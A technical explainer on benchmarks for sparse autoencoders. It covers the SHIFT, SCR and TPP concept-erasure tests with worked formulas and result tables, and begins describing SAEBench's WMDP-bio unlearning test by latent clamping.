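Marks and colleagues first searched SAEs at several points in every layer for the latents that most affected the classifier's output, and found 67. For each one, they read the passages on which it was most active and looked at the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including one that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They set all 55 to zero and tested the classifier on the balanced set. In an optional last step, they trained the classifier further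 on the ambiguous set with the latents still ablated.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Profession accuracy, worst group | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| Concept Bottleneck Probing | 83.3% | 67.7% | 60.1% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5% | 41.5% | 73.2% |
| Feature skyline | 88.5% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
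| Oracle | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

A gender accuracy of 50% is chance, so lower values in that column are better, down to 50%. Concept Bottleneck Probing trains a classifier only on numbers, each measuring how close the activation is to the vector for a named concept. The two skylines use the balanced set's labels, which SHIFT does not use, to find the 55 neurons, or the 55 latents, with the largest effect on gender accuracy. The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced set. Marks and colleagues also tried to run SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

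The overall profession accuracy and the gender accuracy are enough to work out where the errors fall. The classifier gives one answer per biography, and Marks and colleagues graded that answer against both labels. For male professors and female nurses the two grades always agree, while for male nurses and female professors exactly one of them is "correct". Let $c$ be the accuracy on the first two groups, and $m$ the profession accuracy on the other two. Then

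$$\text{profession} = \frac{c + m}{2}, \qquad \text{gender} = \frac{c + (1 - m)}{2}.$$

For the original classifier this gives $c = 99\%$ and $m = 25\%$, so it was almost perfect on people who fitted the pattern but misclassified about three quarters of those who didn't. SHIFT raised $m$ to about 85% but lowered $c$ to about 93%. Further training recovered a little over a third of the loss in $c$.

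SHIFT matched the feature skyline on average accuracy and beat it on worst-group accuracy, so people reading the latents chose at least as well as a procedure with access to the labels. But the test covered only one pair of professions in a very small model, and the judges knew what to look for because they had built the gender confound themselves.

A later replication suggests that the task was also fairly easy. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, repeated the repair with different sets of SAEs. With SAEs on the embedding and on layers 0 to 4, profession accuracy rose from 59% to 88%. With the embedding SAE alone, it reached 86%. The embedding is each token's vector before the first layer, so ablating latents there is close to blanking out words such as "she". A single SAE of a newer type, on the residual stream of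 layer 4, reached 90%. By that layer the model has mixed information from different words, so this result is better evidence that an SAE can separate gender from profession.

### The automated version

The same 2024 paper replaced the human judge with a fixed rule, and SAEBench adopted the result as SCR. SCR uses eight pairs of classes. Four come from Bias in Bios: professor and nurse, architect and journalist, surgeon and psychologist, and attorney and teacher. The other four come from Amazon Reviews: books and CDs, software and electronics, pet supplies and office products, and industrial supplies and toys. In the Amazon pairs, product category replaces profession and review sentiment replaces gender. Few datasets have two labels that an experimenter can force to coincide, so the 2024 paper also introduced TPP, a test that needs only one.

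For each pair, the experimenter builds a biased set and a balanced set as Marks and colleagues did, and trains a linear probe on the biased one. A second probe learns to predict the unwanted signal, which for the biographies is gender. The experimenter ranks the latents with this second probe, sets the top $N$ to zero, and adds the reconstruction error term back. The experimenter then tests the biased probe on the balanced set without retraining it.

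The test works only if the biased probe has learned to use both profession and gender. Without gender there is no bias to remove, and without profession the probe cannot improve once gender is removed. Adding the two equations above shows that a biased probe's accuracies on profession and gender sum to $c + \tfrac{1}{2}$, which is at most 1.5, so their average is at most 75%. The split between the two accuracies depends on the language model and on how the probe is trained. In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues found that with large training batches on Gemma-2-2B, the probe's gender accuracy stayed below 55%. Smaller batches gave a more even mixture, and SAEBench uses batches of 16.

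Even so, the probes relied mostly on gender in Pythia-70M and mostly on profession in Gemma-2-2B. To get a measurable improvement on Gemma-2-2B, the experimenters had to reverse the task, removing profession to make the probe better at predicting gender. The table gives the accuracies on balanced data before the edit and after the best edit with any SAE.

| Model | Pair | Concept removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
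|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Professor / nurse | Gender | 0.77 → 0.52 | 0.72 → 0.91 |
| Pythia-70M | Architect / journalist | Gender | 0.86 → 0.53 | 0.63 → 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Professor / nurse | Profession | 0.64 → 0.83 | 0.86 → 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Architect / journalist | Profession | 0.69 → 0.94 | 0.80 → 0.55 |

SCR measures whether the SAE represents two concepts in different latents, and it treats the two concepts as interchangeable. The usual description of SCR as removing gender bias therefore fits only some of its results.

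### How an ablation moves the probe

Let $w$ be the weights of the biased probe, $c_0$ its constant, and $L$ the set of ablated latents. Because the error term goes back in, the edited activation is $x' = x - \sum_{j \in L} h_j d_j$, and the probe's output becomes

$$w \cdot x' + c_0 = (w \cdot x + c_0) - \sum_{j \in L} h_j\,(w \cdot d_j).$$

The encoder supplies $h_j$, which determines whether the latent matters for this text, and the decoder supplies the direction $d_j$. If $d_j$ is perpendicular to $w$, ablating the latent has no effect on the probe, even if the latent is reliably active on biographies of women. Chanin confirmed that the SCR score depends on the decoder by shuffling a real SAE's decoder directions among its latents while leaving the encoder unchanged. The score fell from 0.208 to −0.002.

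To illustrate the formula with an invented example, suppose that a positive output means "nurse" and the biography describes a female professor. A latent for female pronouns has an activation of 4 and a dot product with $w$ of 0.3, so it contributes 1.2. A latent for female first names contributes $2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$, and a latent for university teaching contributes $5 \times (-0.2) = -1.0$. Everything else, including the constant and the error term, adds 0.3.

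| Latents set to zero | Output | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | Nurse |
| Pronouns | 0.1 | Nurse |
| Pronouns and first names | −0.7 | Professor |
| Pronouns, first names and teaching | 0.3 | Nurse |

The probe classifies this biography correctly only when the edit removes both gender latents and leaves the teaching latent in place. If the SAE had a single latent for "woman who teaches at a university", removing the gender information would also remove the teaching information.

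### Choosing the latents

The ranking follows from the same formula, averaged over many texts. With $w_g$ for the weights of the gender probe, and $\bar h_j^{+}$ and $\bar h_j^{-}$ for the latent's mean activation on biographies of women and of men, the attribution score of latent $j$ is

$$I_j = (w_g \cdot d_j)\,(\bar h_j^{+} - \bar h_j^{-}).$$

Ablating the latent lowers the gender probe's mean output by $(w_g \cdot d_j)\,\bar h_j^{+}$ on women's biographies and by $(w_g \cdot d_j)\,\bar h_j^{-}$ on men's. $I_j$ therefore equals the amount by which the ablation narrows the gap between the two groups' mean outputs. A latent active on every full stop gets a score near zero even if its direction is close to $w_g$, because it is equally active in both groups. When the probe and the SAE are at the same layer, the calculation needs only stored activations.

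SCR ranks latents by the absolute value of $I_j$, so it can select latents with a negative $I_j$, which reduce the gender signal. Ablating one of these widens the gap. SCR also ranks latents using the gender probe but tests the ablation on the biased probe, so ablating a latent that matters a lot to the gender probe improves the SCR score only if the biased probe also gives some weight to that latent's direction.

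The SAEBench paper, which defines the test, selects latents by absolute attribution score, and Karvonen and colleagues give the same rule on the benchmark's web page. Chanin's audit incorrectly describes the rule as picking the latents with the largest difference in mean activation between the two groups. That difference is only the second factor of $I_j$, and using it alone would make the choice independent of the decoder. The audit's figures are probably unaffected. For a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, Chanin obtained a mean SCR score of 0.287 with ten latents ablated, against 0.284 in SAEBench's published results, and such a close match would be unlikely if the two had chosen latents by different rules.

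SHIFT was unusual because it was designed for people who have no gender labels that are independent of profession. Automatic selection needs such labels for its gender probe, and the SCR rule corresponds to the feature skyline of Marks and colleagues. Automatic selection is reasonable in a benchmark because it keeps the human judge's skill from affecting the score, but a high SCR score doesn't show that a person reading the latents could have made the same repair.

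In their 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues also tested a version closer to SHIFT. It ranks latents by their effect on the biased probe, then uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge which of them relate to the concept to be removed. The model was given the five passages on which a latent was most active and the five words it most promoted, and rated the latent's relation to each concept from 0 to 4. The researchers labelled 60 examples themselves and adjusted the prompt where the model's ratings differed from theirs. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Across SAEs, scores before and after the model's filter had a correlation of 0.81. The model also rated most of the latents chosen through the gender probe as interpretable.

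This supports using automatic selection to rank SAEs, but it is weaker evidence that a careful reader would call the chosen latents "gender". A kappa of 0.44 is modest, particularly after tuning. The filter kept any latent rated 1 or higher, and the instructions allowed a 1 when no passage was directly related to the concept and only single words were distantly related to it. A correlation of 0.81 also leaves about a third of the variation in one set of scores unexplained by the other.

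### The score

SCR reports how much of the possible improvement the ablation achieved:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

All three terms are accuracies at predicting the concept that should remain, measured on the balanced set. $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy before the edit, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the edit, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on that concept.

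As an invented example, suppose the biased probe classifies professions with 0.62 accuracy and the oracle with 0.92. If ablating 20 latents raises the biased probe's accuracy to 0.80, the score is $0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6$. An edit that changes nothing scores 0 on this test, but about 0.5 in RAVEL.

If the accuracy falls to 0.56 instead, the score is $-0.06 / 0.30 = -0.2$. A negative score means the edit made the probe worse at predicting profession. This happens when the selected latents carry more of the profession information the probe needs than of the gender information that misleads it. In the biography example, ablating only the teaching latent would move the output from 1.3 to 2.3, further from the right answer. A small negative score may also be sampling error around a true score of zero.

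Applying the same formula to the SHIFT results shows that SHIFT closed 0.86 of the gap between the original classifier and the oracle, compared with 0.69 for Concept Bottleneck Probing and 0.44 for the neuron skyline. With further training, SHIFT scored slightly above 1 because its accuracy of 93.1% exceeded the oracle's 93.0%.

Dividing by the gap makes scores comparable across pairs but magnifies noise when the gap is small. One percentage point of accuracy changes the score by about 0.03 when the gap is 30 points and by 0.125 when it is 8. The Gemma-2-2B probe for professors and nurses already had a profession accuracy of 0.86 before any edit, so removing gender could have improved it only slightly, and the score would have been unstable.

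### Why zero ablation has to find every latent

Karvonen and colleagues chose zero ablation for SCR and TPP because they wanted to test completeness, meaning whether a small set of latents captures the whole of a concept. The invented biography shows why a larger change to a few latents would not test this. Setting the pronoun latent to zero was not enough, because the first-name latent still contributed 0.8. Clamping the pronoun latent to −2 instead would change its contribution from 1.2 to −0.6, so the output would fall from 1.3 to −0.5 and the prediction would become "professor". The first-name latent would be as active as before, but the clamped latent would outweigh it. Zero ablation can't outweigh other latents in this way, because it only removes the ablated latent's own contribution.

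Measured scores show how widely an SAE can spread a concept. For the Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, Chanin reports these averages over five runs:

| Latents ablated | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR score | 0.048 | 0.114 | 0.174 | 0.263 | 0.349 | 0.364 |

Ablating ten latents closes about a sixth of the gap, and ablating fifty closes about a third. The next fifty add almost nothing, and by 500 the score has slipped to 0.351. If a handful of latents had captured the unwanted concept cleanly, the score would have climbed steeply and then levelled off near 1.

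Part of the shortfall may lie outside the dictionary. Writing the activation as reconstruction plus error splits the probe's output into

$$w \cdot x + c_0 = \sum_j h_j\,(w \cdot d_j) + w \cdot b_D + w \cdot \varepsilon + c_0 .$$

The choice of latents has no effect on $w \cdot \varepsilon$. If the SAE fails to reconstruct some of the gender information, that information remains in the error term, which is added back to the activation after the edit, and it continues to bias the probe's predictions. This rightly lowers the SAE's SCR score, but we can't tell from the score alone whether the cause is poor reconstruction, a bad choice of latents, or latents that mix the two concepts.

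Zero ablation is stricter than steering, but a good score still doesn't prove that all the gender information was removed. The probe's prediction depends only on whether its output is above or below zero. If the female professor's biography had more about teaching, so that the teaching latent contributed −1.6, the output would start at 0.7, and ablating the pronoun latent alone would lower it to −0.5. The prediction would be correct even though the first-name latent still indicated that the person was a woman. A new probe trained on the edited activations might then recover gender easily, but SCR doesn't train one.

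Direct methods of concept erasure work without an SAE. The 2024 paper cites several, including the linear methods R-LACE and LEACE, but does not test them on SCR because its stated goal was to measure progress in SAEs, not to improve on the best erasure technique. SAEBench acknowledges that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks, but it also gives no SCR figure for direct erasure. The published scores therefore don't show whether an SAE is a good tool for this job compared with a method built for it.

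### What the probe reads and what the model uses

In SCR, the experimenter stores activations from one layer of the language model, edits them, and passes them straight to the probe without running the model again. This makes the test quick. It also means that later layers can't cause a low score, as they may in RAVEL when they infer one fact from another.

However, we can infer little about the language model itself from a high score. A probe is trained to find any direction that separates the labels, and the model's later layers may not use that direction. Ablating the latents would then fix the probe without changing anything the model writes. The model may also hold gender in several directions and use all of them, while the probe relies mainly on one. SAEBench makes this more likely by training its probes with a penalty on the size of the weights, which discourages a probe from using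 a second copy of information it already has. The edit could then stop the probe from using gender while the model still continued a biography of a woman with "she" as before.

SHIFT came somewhat closer to testing the model's own computation. It made many of its ablations in early layers, and the later layers then processed the edited activations before they reached the classifier. The edit's effect therefore had to last through those later layers, although it was still measured with a classifier.

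*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) sets a more direct standard for erasure, which refers to the output of the model under edit. If $M(x)$ is the label that a model gives to input $x$, and $c$ is the concept to erase, the ideal edited model $M'$ satisfies

$$M'(x) \neq M(x) \ \text{ if } M(x) = c, \qquad M'(x) = M(x) \ \text{ if } M(x) \neq c .$$

The paper also questions the use of zero ablation, which treats all of a latent's values alike and so removes whatever the latent contributes to other concepts. The paper finds that some neurons and SAE latents have activation values for different concepts that overlap in some ranges and separate in others. It therefore proposes suppressing activations strongly in ranges distinctive of the target concept and only lightly in ranges shared with other concepts.

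How much the weaker readout matters depends on what the result is for. Marks and colleagues wanted to repair a classifier, and someone who plans to use such a classifier cares about its accuracy on balanced data. But that accuracy is indirect evidence for the claim that the language model no longer takes gender into account. Testing that claim would require running the model on the edited activations and examining what it writes.

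## Targeted Probe Perturbation: disturbing one class and sparing the rest

Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) measures whether setting a few latents to zero can disable a classifier for one class while the classifiers for related classes keep working. TPP needs only one label per text, whereas SCR needs two, so it can use almost any dataset that sorts texts into classes.

SAEBench takes five classes from each of the two datasets it uses for SCR. The professions are accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. The product categories are toys and games, cell phones and accessories, industrial and scientific supplies, musical instruments, and electronics. Some of these classes are closely related, so a latent for battery life, for example, would be useful evidence for both cell phones and electronics.

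### One probe and one set of latents per class

For each class, the experimenter trains a linear probe to decide whether a text belongs to it. The dentist probe, for example, learns from biographies of dentists and a random mix of biographies from the other four professions. Karvonen and colleagues use 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, each cut to 128 tokens. The probes take the model's activations as input, not the SAE's latents, so the same probes can be used to test every SAE at a given layer. Chanin describes the setup differently, with four professions and probes trained on latents. Only the description seems to be wrong, because the scores nearly match. With 50 latents ablated, Chanin's average for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents is 0.138, against 0.140 in SAEBench's published results.

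The experimenter then ranks the latents for each class by the attribution score $I_j$ from SCR, calculated from the weights $w$ of the class's own probe and the mean activations inside and outside the class. SCR ranks by absolute value, but TPP takes the $N$ highest signed scores, because ablating a latent with a strongly negative score would make the class easier for the probe to detect.

Next, the experimenter sets the dentist latents to zero, adds the reconstruction error term back, and runs all five probes, without retraining, on the edited activations. Repeating this with each class's latents gives a five-by-five grid of accuracies. The five entries on the diagonal show how much each class's latents matter to its own probe, and the other twenty show the side effects on the other classes' probes. As in SCR, the readout is a probe, so the grid doesn't show what the language model would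 write.

### The score and its sign

Let $A_k$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $k$ before any edit, and $A_{i,k}$ its accuracy after the latents for class $i$ have gone to zero. The score is the average drop on the diagonal minus the average drop elsewhere:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=k}{\text{mean}}\,(A_k - A_{i,k}) \;-\; \underset{i \neq k}{\text{mean}}\,(A_k - A_{i,k})$$

The SAEBench paper prints each difference in the reverse order, as $A_{i,k} - A_k$. Taken literally, that formula gives a good SAE a negative score, because the targeted probe's accuracy falls. The benchmark's software records drops as positive numbers, and Chanin also defines the score as the drop in the targeted class minus the drop in the others. All the scores below follow this convention, so higher is better.

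The tables below use invented numbers for three professions. Each entry is a probe's accuracy after the edit. In the first SAE, each profession has its own latents.

| Clean SAE | Accountant probe | Attorney probe | Dentist probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Accountant latents ablated | **0.60** | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Attorney latents ablated | 0.91 | **0.58** | 0.96 |
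| Dentist latents ablated | 0.93 | 0.92 | **0.56** |

The drops on the diagonal are 0.34, 0.34 and 0.40, which average 0.36. The six other drops add up to 0.06 and average 0.01, so the score is 0.35. The formula as printed would give −0.35.

In the second SAE, accountants and attorneys share latents for such things as partnerships, clients and professional licences.

| Entangled SAE | Accountant probe | Attorney probe | Dentist probe |
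|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Accountant latents ablated | **0.62** | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Attorney latents ablated | 0.68 | **0.58** | 0.92 |
| Dentist latents ablated | 0.88 | 0.88 | **0.54** |

The mean drop on the diagonal is again 0.36, but the mean drop elsewhere is now 0.12, so the score falls to 0.24. The score varies widely between classes. Calculated row by row, it is 0.37 for dentists but only 0.16 for accountants.

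The accuracies before the edit cancel out of the formula because each $A_k$ has the same weight in both averages. The score is the mean of the off-diagonal entries minus the mean of the diagonal ones, which in the clean example is $0.93 - 0.58 = 0.35$. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), which applied TPP to GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes, leaves the accuracies before the edit out of the formula but puts the diagonal mean first, so its version has the same sign problem.

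The baselines still limit how high the score can go. If half of the test texts belong to the class, a probe that has no evidence left and always answers "no" is still right half the time. A probe that starts at 0.95 accuracy can therefore lose only about 0.45, which is roughly the highest possible score. Karvonen and colleagues warn that this makes scores hard to compare between language models, and they use it to explain why SAEs trained on a model with random weights outscored SAEs trained on the real one.

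### When the other probes suffer too

A score of zero can mean that the edit did nothing or that it damaged every probe equally. Intermediate scores are also ambiguous. An edit that lowers the target's accuracy by 0.10 and leaves the others untouched scores 0.10, while one that lowers the target's by 0.40 and the others' by 0.20 scores 0.20, despite far worse side effects. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) argues that TPP favours whichever method changes the activation more, because it is a difference between drops and not a ratio.

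SAEBench's software records the two drops separately. The table shows them for a Matryoshka SAE with about 33,000 latents on layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B. In this type of SAE, each nested part of the dictionary is trained to reconstruct the activation on its own.

| Latents ablated | Professions: own probe's drop | Professions: other probes' drop | Professions: score | Products: own probe's drop | Products: other probes' drop | Products: score |
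|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.179 | 0.027 | 0.152 | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.404 | 0.130 | 0.274 | 0.145 | 0.016 | 0.129 |
| 100 | 0.462 | 0.312 | 0.150 | 0.410 | 0.040 | 0.371 |
| 500 | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.090 | 0.431 | 0.057 | 0.374 |

For professions, ablating ten latents brings the targeted probe's accuracy most of the way down to chance. Ablating more can lower it only a little further but keeps damaging the other probes, so the score falls. For products, it takes about a hundred latents to bring the targeted probe to the same point, and the other probes are barely affected, so the score rises as more latents are ablated. SAEBench averages the two datasets, so these opposite trends partly cancel, and the average score is 0.201 at ten latents, 0.260 at a hundred and 0.232 at five hundred.

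Ablating one class's latents can damage another class's probe even if the two classes share no latents. For example, signs of dentistry may lower the attorney probe's score. Ablating latents that are active only on dentists' biographies would remove that effect, and the probe might then misclassify some dentists as attorneys. If the test texts are half attorneys and half an even mix of the other four professions, dentists make up one eighth of them, so these errors could lower the probe's accuracy by at most 0.125. The drop of 0.373 in the table is about three times that, so the sets of 500 latents must include many that are active on several professions.

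### Why ten latents barely move a probe

Most SAEs for which Chanin gives scores do much worse than this one when only a few latents are ablated. For the Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the averages over five runs are:

| Latents ablated | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP score | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.157 | 0.345 |

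If the other probes are unharmed and half of the test texts belong to the target class, an accuracy drop of 0.025 means that the probe misclassifies about another 5% of the texts in its class. At 100 latents the figure is 31%, and at 500 it is 69%. Editing 500 latents therefore has a large and fairly selective effect, but that is far more latents than a person would want to read. At 20 latents, the number Karvonen and colleagues chose as practical for manual analysis, the score is only a tenth of the maximum of about 0.45. Scores for small sets also vary too much between runs to be a good basis for comparing SAEs.

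The same SAE had an SCR score of 0.174 with ten latents ablated. SCR is measured as a share of the possible improvement, so the comparable TPP figure is $0.025 / 0.45$, or about 0.06. One likely reason for the gap is that SCR's biased probe receives conflicting evidence about female professors and male nurses, which leaves its output close to the threshold. A probe for dentists usually has plenty of consistent evidence, and an edit has to remove most of it before the probe's classification changes.

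Removing ten latents may leave the probe's answer unchanged for either of two reasons. The evidence may be spread so thinly that the ten hold little of it, or it may be redundant, so that the ten hold plenty but the remaining latents still hold enough. In this invented example, the probe's output for a dentist's biography is the sum of the latents' contributions minus 2, and a positive output means "dentist".

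| | Thinly spread | Redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with evidence | 80, contributing 0.1 each | 20, contributing 0.4 each |
| Output before the edit | 6 | 6 |
| Output with ten ablated | 5 | 2 |
| Output with only those ten kept | −1 | 2 |

TPP can't distinguish the two cases because the prediction after ablation is "dentist" in both. We can tell them apart by keeping only the ten latents. If those latents are enough to recognise a dentist, the evidence was redundant.

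Sparse probing resembles this second experiment, because it trains a new probe on only a few latents. For the same 65,000-latent SAE, Chanin reports that probes trained on five latents were right 85% of the time, while ablating five latents gives a TPP score of only 0.010. This suggests redundancy is a large part of the explanation. But the comparison is loose, since sparse probing also includes other tasks, such as identifying a text's language, and selects its latents by a different rule.

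A more direct check would use the attribution scores. The gap between the probe's mean output inside and outside the class is

$$w \cdot (\bar x^{+} - \bar x^{-}) = \sum_j I_j + w \cdot (\bar\varepsilon^{+} - \bar\varepsilon^{-}),$$

so dividing the sum of the ten largest $I_j$ by the whole gap gives the share that those ten latents carry. A small share would point to thinly spread evidence. A large share combined with an unchanged accuracy would point to redundancy. The last term is the part of the gap that lies in the reconstruction error.

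Comparing SAEs at the same layer helps separate the SAE's effect on the score from the probe's. With 100 latents ablated, the Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents scores 0.220, and the wider one scores 0.157. Feature splitting in the wider SAE could explain the difference, but redundant clues in the biographies can't, because the texts and the model's activations are the same for both.

Methods other than SAEs can also spread a concept across several features. *The Signs Were Always There* applied TPP on Gemma 3-4B to a method that uses the activation's raw coordinates and needs no training. Removing a concept meant ablating several groups of features, but once enough were ablated, the removal was as clean as with an SAE, and cleaner at the largest ablation budget.

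### What the 2024 paper found

When Karvonen and colleagues introduced TPP in 2024, they had no principled way to choose $N$. They raised it until the scores of different SAEs differed by a statistically significant amount, and found that larger models needed more latents. On Gemma-2-2B they ablated up to 50. Choosing $N$ this way makes the test better at distinguishing SAEs, but it doesn't show how many latents a good SAE should use to represent a profession.

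At layer 19, the newer designs, TopK and JumpReLU, clearly beat the standard ReLU SAE. TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations, and JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. The JumpReLU SAEs came from Gemma Scope, while Karvonen and colleagues trained the others on 200 million tokens, so the comparison with JumpReLU mixes the effects of design and training.

They also tested six TopK and six standard SAEs at several points during training. The TopK SAEs reached 80% of their final score after 10% of training, and the standard ones after 31%. Scores rose on average throughout training, which Karvonen and colleagues took as a sign that the test was measuring something useful. However, Chanin later found that scores for 50 or more latents fell as training went on.

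The 2024 version of TPP could use the same language-model filter as SCR. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.88, slightly higher than the 0.81 for SCR. SAEBench leaves the filter out to avoid its cost and possible biases. But the two versions gave different results for an untrained standard SAE, which scored fairly well without the filter. Karvonen and colleagues attributed this to the SAE's density, with about 9,000 latents active at once, almost four times the activation's 2,304 dimensions. The results began to agree only once training had made the SAE sparser.

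## Unlearning: suppressing hazardous biology knowledge through selected latents

The Unlearning test measures how much an edit can lower a language model's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology without lowering its accuracy on unrelated subjects. Like RAVEL, it is scored on the model's own answers. It clamps latents to negative values, following a 2024 experiment in which setting a latent to zero changed nothing.

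### The questions

The unlearning test measures hazardous knowledge with WMDP-bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). WMDP has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, including 1,273 on biology. WMDP also supplies a "forget" corpus of text related to the hazardous material and a "retain" corpus of harmless text from the same field. The questions are only a proxy, since a model that answers them correctly may still be unable to help anyone cause harm.

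The test also checks the model's other abilities using MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a large collection of exam questions. It uses four subjects: high school US history, high school geography, college computer science and human aging. If accuracy on these falls, the edit has damaged something besides biology knowledge, perhaps the general ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

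In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) kept only the questions that the unedited model answered correctly under all 24 orders of the four options. This was meant to exclude guesses, which would be right a quarter of the time and reflect no knowledge that an edit could remove. Of the 560 questions that Google's gemma-2b-it had answered correctly, 172 remained. For the newer gemma-2-2b-it, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) count 522 such questions in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*. The unedited model scores 100% on the remaining questions by construction.

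Requiring a correct answer in all 24 orders of the options excludes a model that always picks option A, which would be right in only 6 of them, but it doesn't exclude shortcuts based on the options' wording. Farrell and colleagues found that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP-bio questions, and that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct. When they deleted the question and showed gemma-2b-it only the options, it still answered 39 of the 172 correctly in every order. On those 39 questions, an edit could lower accuracy just by disrupting such a shortcut.

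### One latent at different strengths

For gemma-2b-it, Farrell and colleagues trained an SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 9 of 18. They studied latent 9163 closely, which is active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. Its activation reached 10.88 on the WMDP biology text but only 2.6 on general web text. They clamped this latent to a range of values on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, where it was active mainly in the correct option.

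| Latent 9163 set to | Model's answer to the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | Correct option, with a probability above 0.99 |
| −5 | Almost unchanged |
| −10 to −15 | The correct option begins to lose probability to one wrong option |
| −18 to −20 | That wrong option, with a probability above 0.99 |

Accuracy on the MMLU subjects did not fall at any value down to −30. Beyond about −20, a stronger clamp had no further effect on the answer but greatly increased the damage to the model's predictions on web text. That damage was still small in absolute terms. Farrell and colleagues also clamped randomly chosen latents that were active on the same question. Some had no effect, and others changed the answer but had large side effects. Only latents related to biology changed the answer with few side effects.

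Clamping to zero was probably not enough because other latents also carried the information needed for the answer, and only a large negative value could outweigh them, as with the pronoun latent in the SCR example. The encoder determines where the edit happens, but the size of the edit depends mostly on the clamp value the experimenter chooses. Clamping to −20 subtracts $22d_j$ where the latent's activation is 2, and still subtracts $20.1d_j$ where it is only 0.1.

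The clamped model gave one wrong option almost all the probability, so it was not simply guessing. It answered wrongly in 19 of the 24 orders of the answer options. With other latents and questions, the number of wrong answers ranged from 2 to 24. Farrell and colleagues distinguish a model that has lost the information, and so should guess inconsistently, from one that has acquired a new false answer and gives it every time. They leave open which result is easier to achieve or more desirable.

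### Several latents, and the comparison with fine-tuning

One latent covers only some of the questions. To choose a larger set, Farrell and colleagues measured how often each latent was active in the WMDP biology corpus and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They discarded latents active on more than a set fraction of WikiText tokens, such as 1%, and from the rest selected those most often active on the biology text.

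This rule uses only the encoder, so it can select a latent that is reliably active on biology but has little effect on the answers. Farrell and colleagues also tried a rule that takes the effect into account. With $m$ for the model's raw score for the correct option minus its average score for the wrong ones, they ranked latents by

$$h_j\,(\nabla_x m \cdot d_j),$$

which estimates how much the latent contributes to the correct answer. They then clamped the 20 highest-ranked latents for each question to −20 and discarded those that spoiled too many MMLU answers. On gemma-2b-it, this rule gave slightly fewer side effects than the frequency rule. However, it selects latents using exam questions, so the choice may fit those particular questions too closely.

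The established alternative was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which changes the model's weights. RMU trains a few layers so that hazardous text produces a meaningless activation while other text produces the same activation as before. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, give its loss in a form equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert x_\theta - s\,u \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert x_\theta - x_{\text{ref}} \rVert_2^2 .$$

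Here $x_\theta$ is the activation of the model being trained, $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's activation on the same text, $u$ is a fixed random direction, and $s$ sets how far the activation should move along $u$. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on keeping activations on the retained text close to the original model's.

Farrell and colleagues compared clamping SAE latents with fine-tuning on gemma-2-2b-it, using a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 3 and clamping 10, 20 or 50 latents. Both methods could lower WMDP-bio accuracy to similar levels. For the same amount of unlearning, clamping damaged MMLU answers more than fine-tuning did, but damaged predictions on web text less. Clamping 10 latents damaged web-text predictions less than clamping 20 or 50. They concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening would have to improve before SAE-based unlearning could match fine-tuning.

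Muhamed and colleagues later compared unlearning methods by the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy each reached while keeping at least 99% of the model's original MMLU accuracy. RMU did best, lowering WMDP-bio accuracy from 100% to 50.00%. The clamping method of Farrell and colleagues lowered it to 59.22%, while four other methods that, like RMU, change the model's weights left it at about 95% or higher.

### SAEBench's sixteen settings

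Karvonen and colleagues turned the frequency rule and the clamping into a score for a single SAE. They measure how often each latent is active on 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens from the WMDP biology corpus and on the same amount of WikiText. They discard latents that are active on more than a set fraction of WikiText tokens, either 0.001 or 0.01. From the remaining latents, they select the 10 or 20 most often active on the biology text and clamp them to −25, −50, −100 or −200 wherever they are active.

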